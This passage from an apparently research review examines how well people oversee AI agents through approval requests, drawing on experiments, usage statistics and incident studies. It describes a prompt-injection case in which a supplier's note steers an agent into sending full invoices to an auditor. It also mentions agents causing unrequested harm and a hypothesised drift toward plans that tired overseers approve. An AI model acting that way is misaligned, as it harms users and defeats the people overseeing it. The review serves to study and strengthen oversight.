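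The 13.6% figure may also be lower than it would be in real work, because the testers used an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose. The drop during long sessions looks like *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, but those who reached 50 requests may have been the people who clicked through fastest from the start.

People can do considerably better when an agent's approval request contains the information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to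 anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, with one of four displays:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
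| The same information, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the invoice example, the last display stated that the file came from full invoices and that sending it would pass them to the auditor, but left the judgment to the reader. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the full log (−7.9 points) has a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. Stating it didn't seem to help when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

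In real use, far fewer than half of requests would be malicious, which changes the balance between the display's benefits and drawbacks. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are malicious and people stay as alert as they were in the experiment, which is optimistic. Compared with the short description, the last display would prevent about 3 dangerous approvals, cause about 58 more needless rejections and take nearly five more hours. That might be worthwhile when an agent makes payments but not when it renames files.

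### What people do with deployed agents

Outside experiments, developers can see how often people approve an agent's permission requests, interrupt the agent or turn the requests off. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and start 25% of interactive sessions with the requests turned off. Its earlier analysis, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times.

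Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but an agent that doesn't wait for approval also gives people more chances to interrupt. People interrupted most often to supply technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

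We can learn very little from a 97% approval rate about how carefully people read requests. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who rejects all 100, plus 2% of the safe requests for other reasons, approves 97% of the total. A user who pays no attention and rejects 3% at random also approves 97% of the total, including about 97 of the dangerous requests.

Anthropic argues that an approval rate this high suggests many people approve by reflex, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. The comparison shows that people don't approve everything, but they may reject plans more often because plans leave more room for disagreement. Planting dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, gives better evidence because the right answer is known.

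Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These rates apply only to flagged sessions. If the systems flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often, for example, serious harm would be more common with auto mode overall. People may also have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

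Reports of accidents have the opposite limitation, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed all actions in advance. In 31, the request for approval didn't make the action's effect clear, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Some reports fall into both groups. We can't tell how much switching off approvals raises the risk without knowing how many people work with and without them.

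Evidence about other companies' agents is thinner. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents about 86 systems in use or on trial. Of these, 68% ran for at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them. The respondents came largely from the researchers' networks and events. They answered between July and October 2025, so the agents in use now may well run for longer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 entries related to safety. It found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents.

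### Whether oversight can be repaired

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make their overseers worse at the job. They build on the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practices the work or follows what is going on, so the operator is least prepared on the rare occasions when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues think agents worsen this problem by producing more text than anyone can read and repeatedly asking for approval.

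Mitchell and colleagues also suggest, though they have not measured it, that this problem could reinforce itself. A tired overseer tends to approve plans that are confident and easy to skim. If a developer then trains the agent on those approvals, the agent learns to write more plans like these, and overseers look even less closely. This depends on developers treating approvals as a sign of good work.

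The experiments support part of this argument. Paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands, and they missed more in longer sessions. People also accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked sensible. The experiments do not establish that using agents erodes people's skill over time. The coding experiment found no link between experience with agents and catching faults, although its 36 participants were too few to rule one out. A convincing test would follow overseers for months and plant faults in the agent's work at intervals.

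Mitchell and colleagues consider better tools necessary but insufficient, because an explanation helps only someone who is still able and willing to think about it. They also want organizations to provide breaks, rotate staff, and have an agent's work approved by people who don't gain from approving it. They suggest planting known errors to check whether overseers are still paying attention. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study fits this view, since people found a display helpful but caught no more errors with it. Hossain and colleagues' results are more encouraging for tools, because unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 24%.

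These results are compatible because the two studies started from different baselines. The standard log in the browsing study already contained a lot of information, and the new display mostly rearranged it. The short description in the approval study left out facts people needed, so adding them made a large difference. Like explanations in general, a display can be very useful only if it gives overseers information they would otherwise lack or overlook.

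Feedback also helped. In the coding experiment, people fixed 28% of silent faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how well they had done on earlier tasks. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Some people had also begun to suspect traps, and an overseer whose agent usually works well has less reason to do so.

Asking for approval at better moments could save reviewers' attention for the requests that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe, because every routine request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Suppose an agent makes 60 requests and the last one is dangerous. By Anthropic's figures, a person who sees all 60 has about a 5% chance of stopping it. If a filter passes on only 10 requests and includes the dangerous one 90% of the time, the chance is about 15%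 (0.9 × the 17% chance of stopping it among 10 requests). This assumes that the number of requests caused the drop in attention. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 requests approved slightly more overreach than people who saw 18, so cutting a fairly short list may not help.

Studies of agents' logs suggest when a person might usefully step in. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and office software, and found that the agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. Interrupting at every error would waste much of an overseer's time. But waiting is safe only when the agent can undo what it has done, and it can't undo a payment or a sent email.

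Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the logs of 95 failed runs. The error that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and in 72% of runs the log contained evidence against it before the run failed. A display that highlighted this evidence might help an overseer more than another summary of the agent's steps. Neither study tested overseers, so it is unknown whether they would notice the evidence or act on it in time.

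Hossain and colleagues propose that software block clear violations and pass uncertain cases to a person, along with a statement of what is missing. Anthropic's test shows why this handover matters. Its automatic check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only 6 of them. But each one was shown to them as an ordinary request, with nothing to mark it as a case the software might have misjudged.
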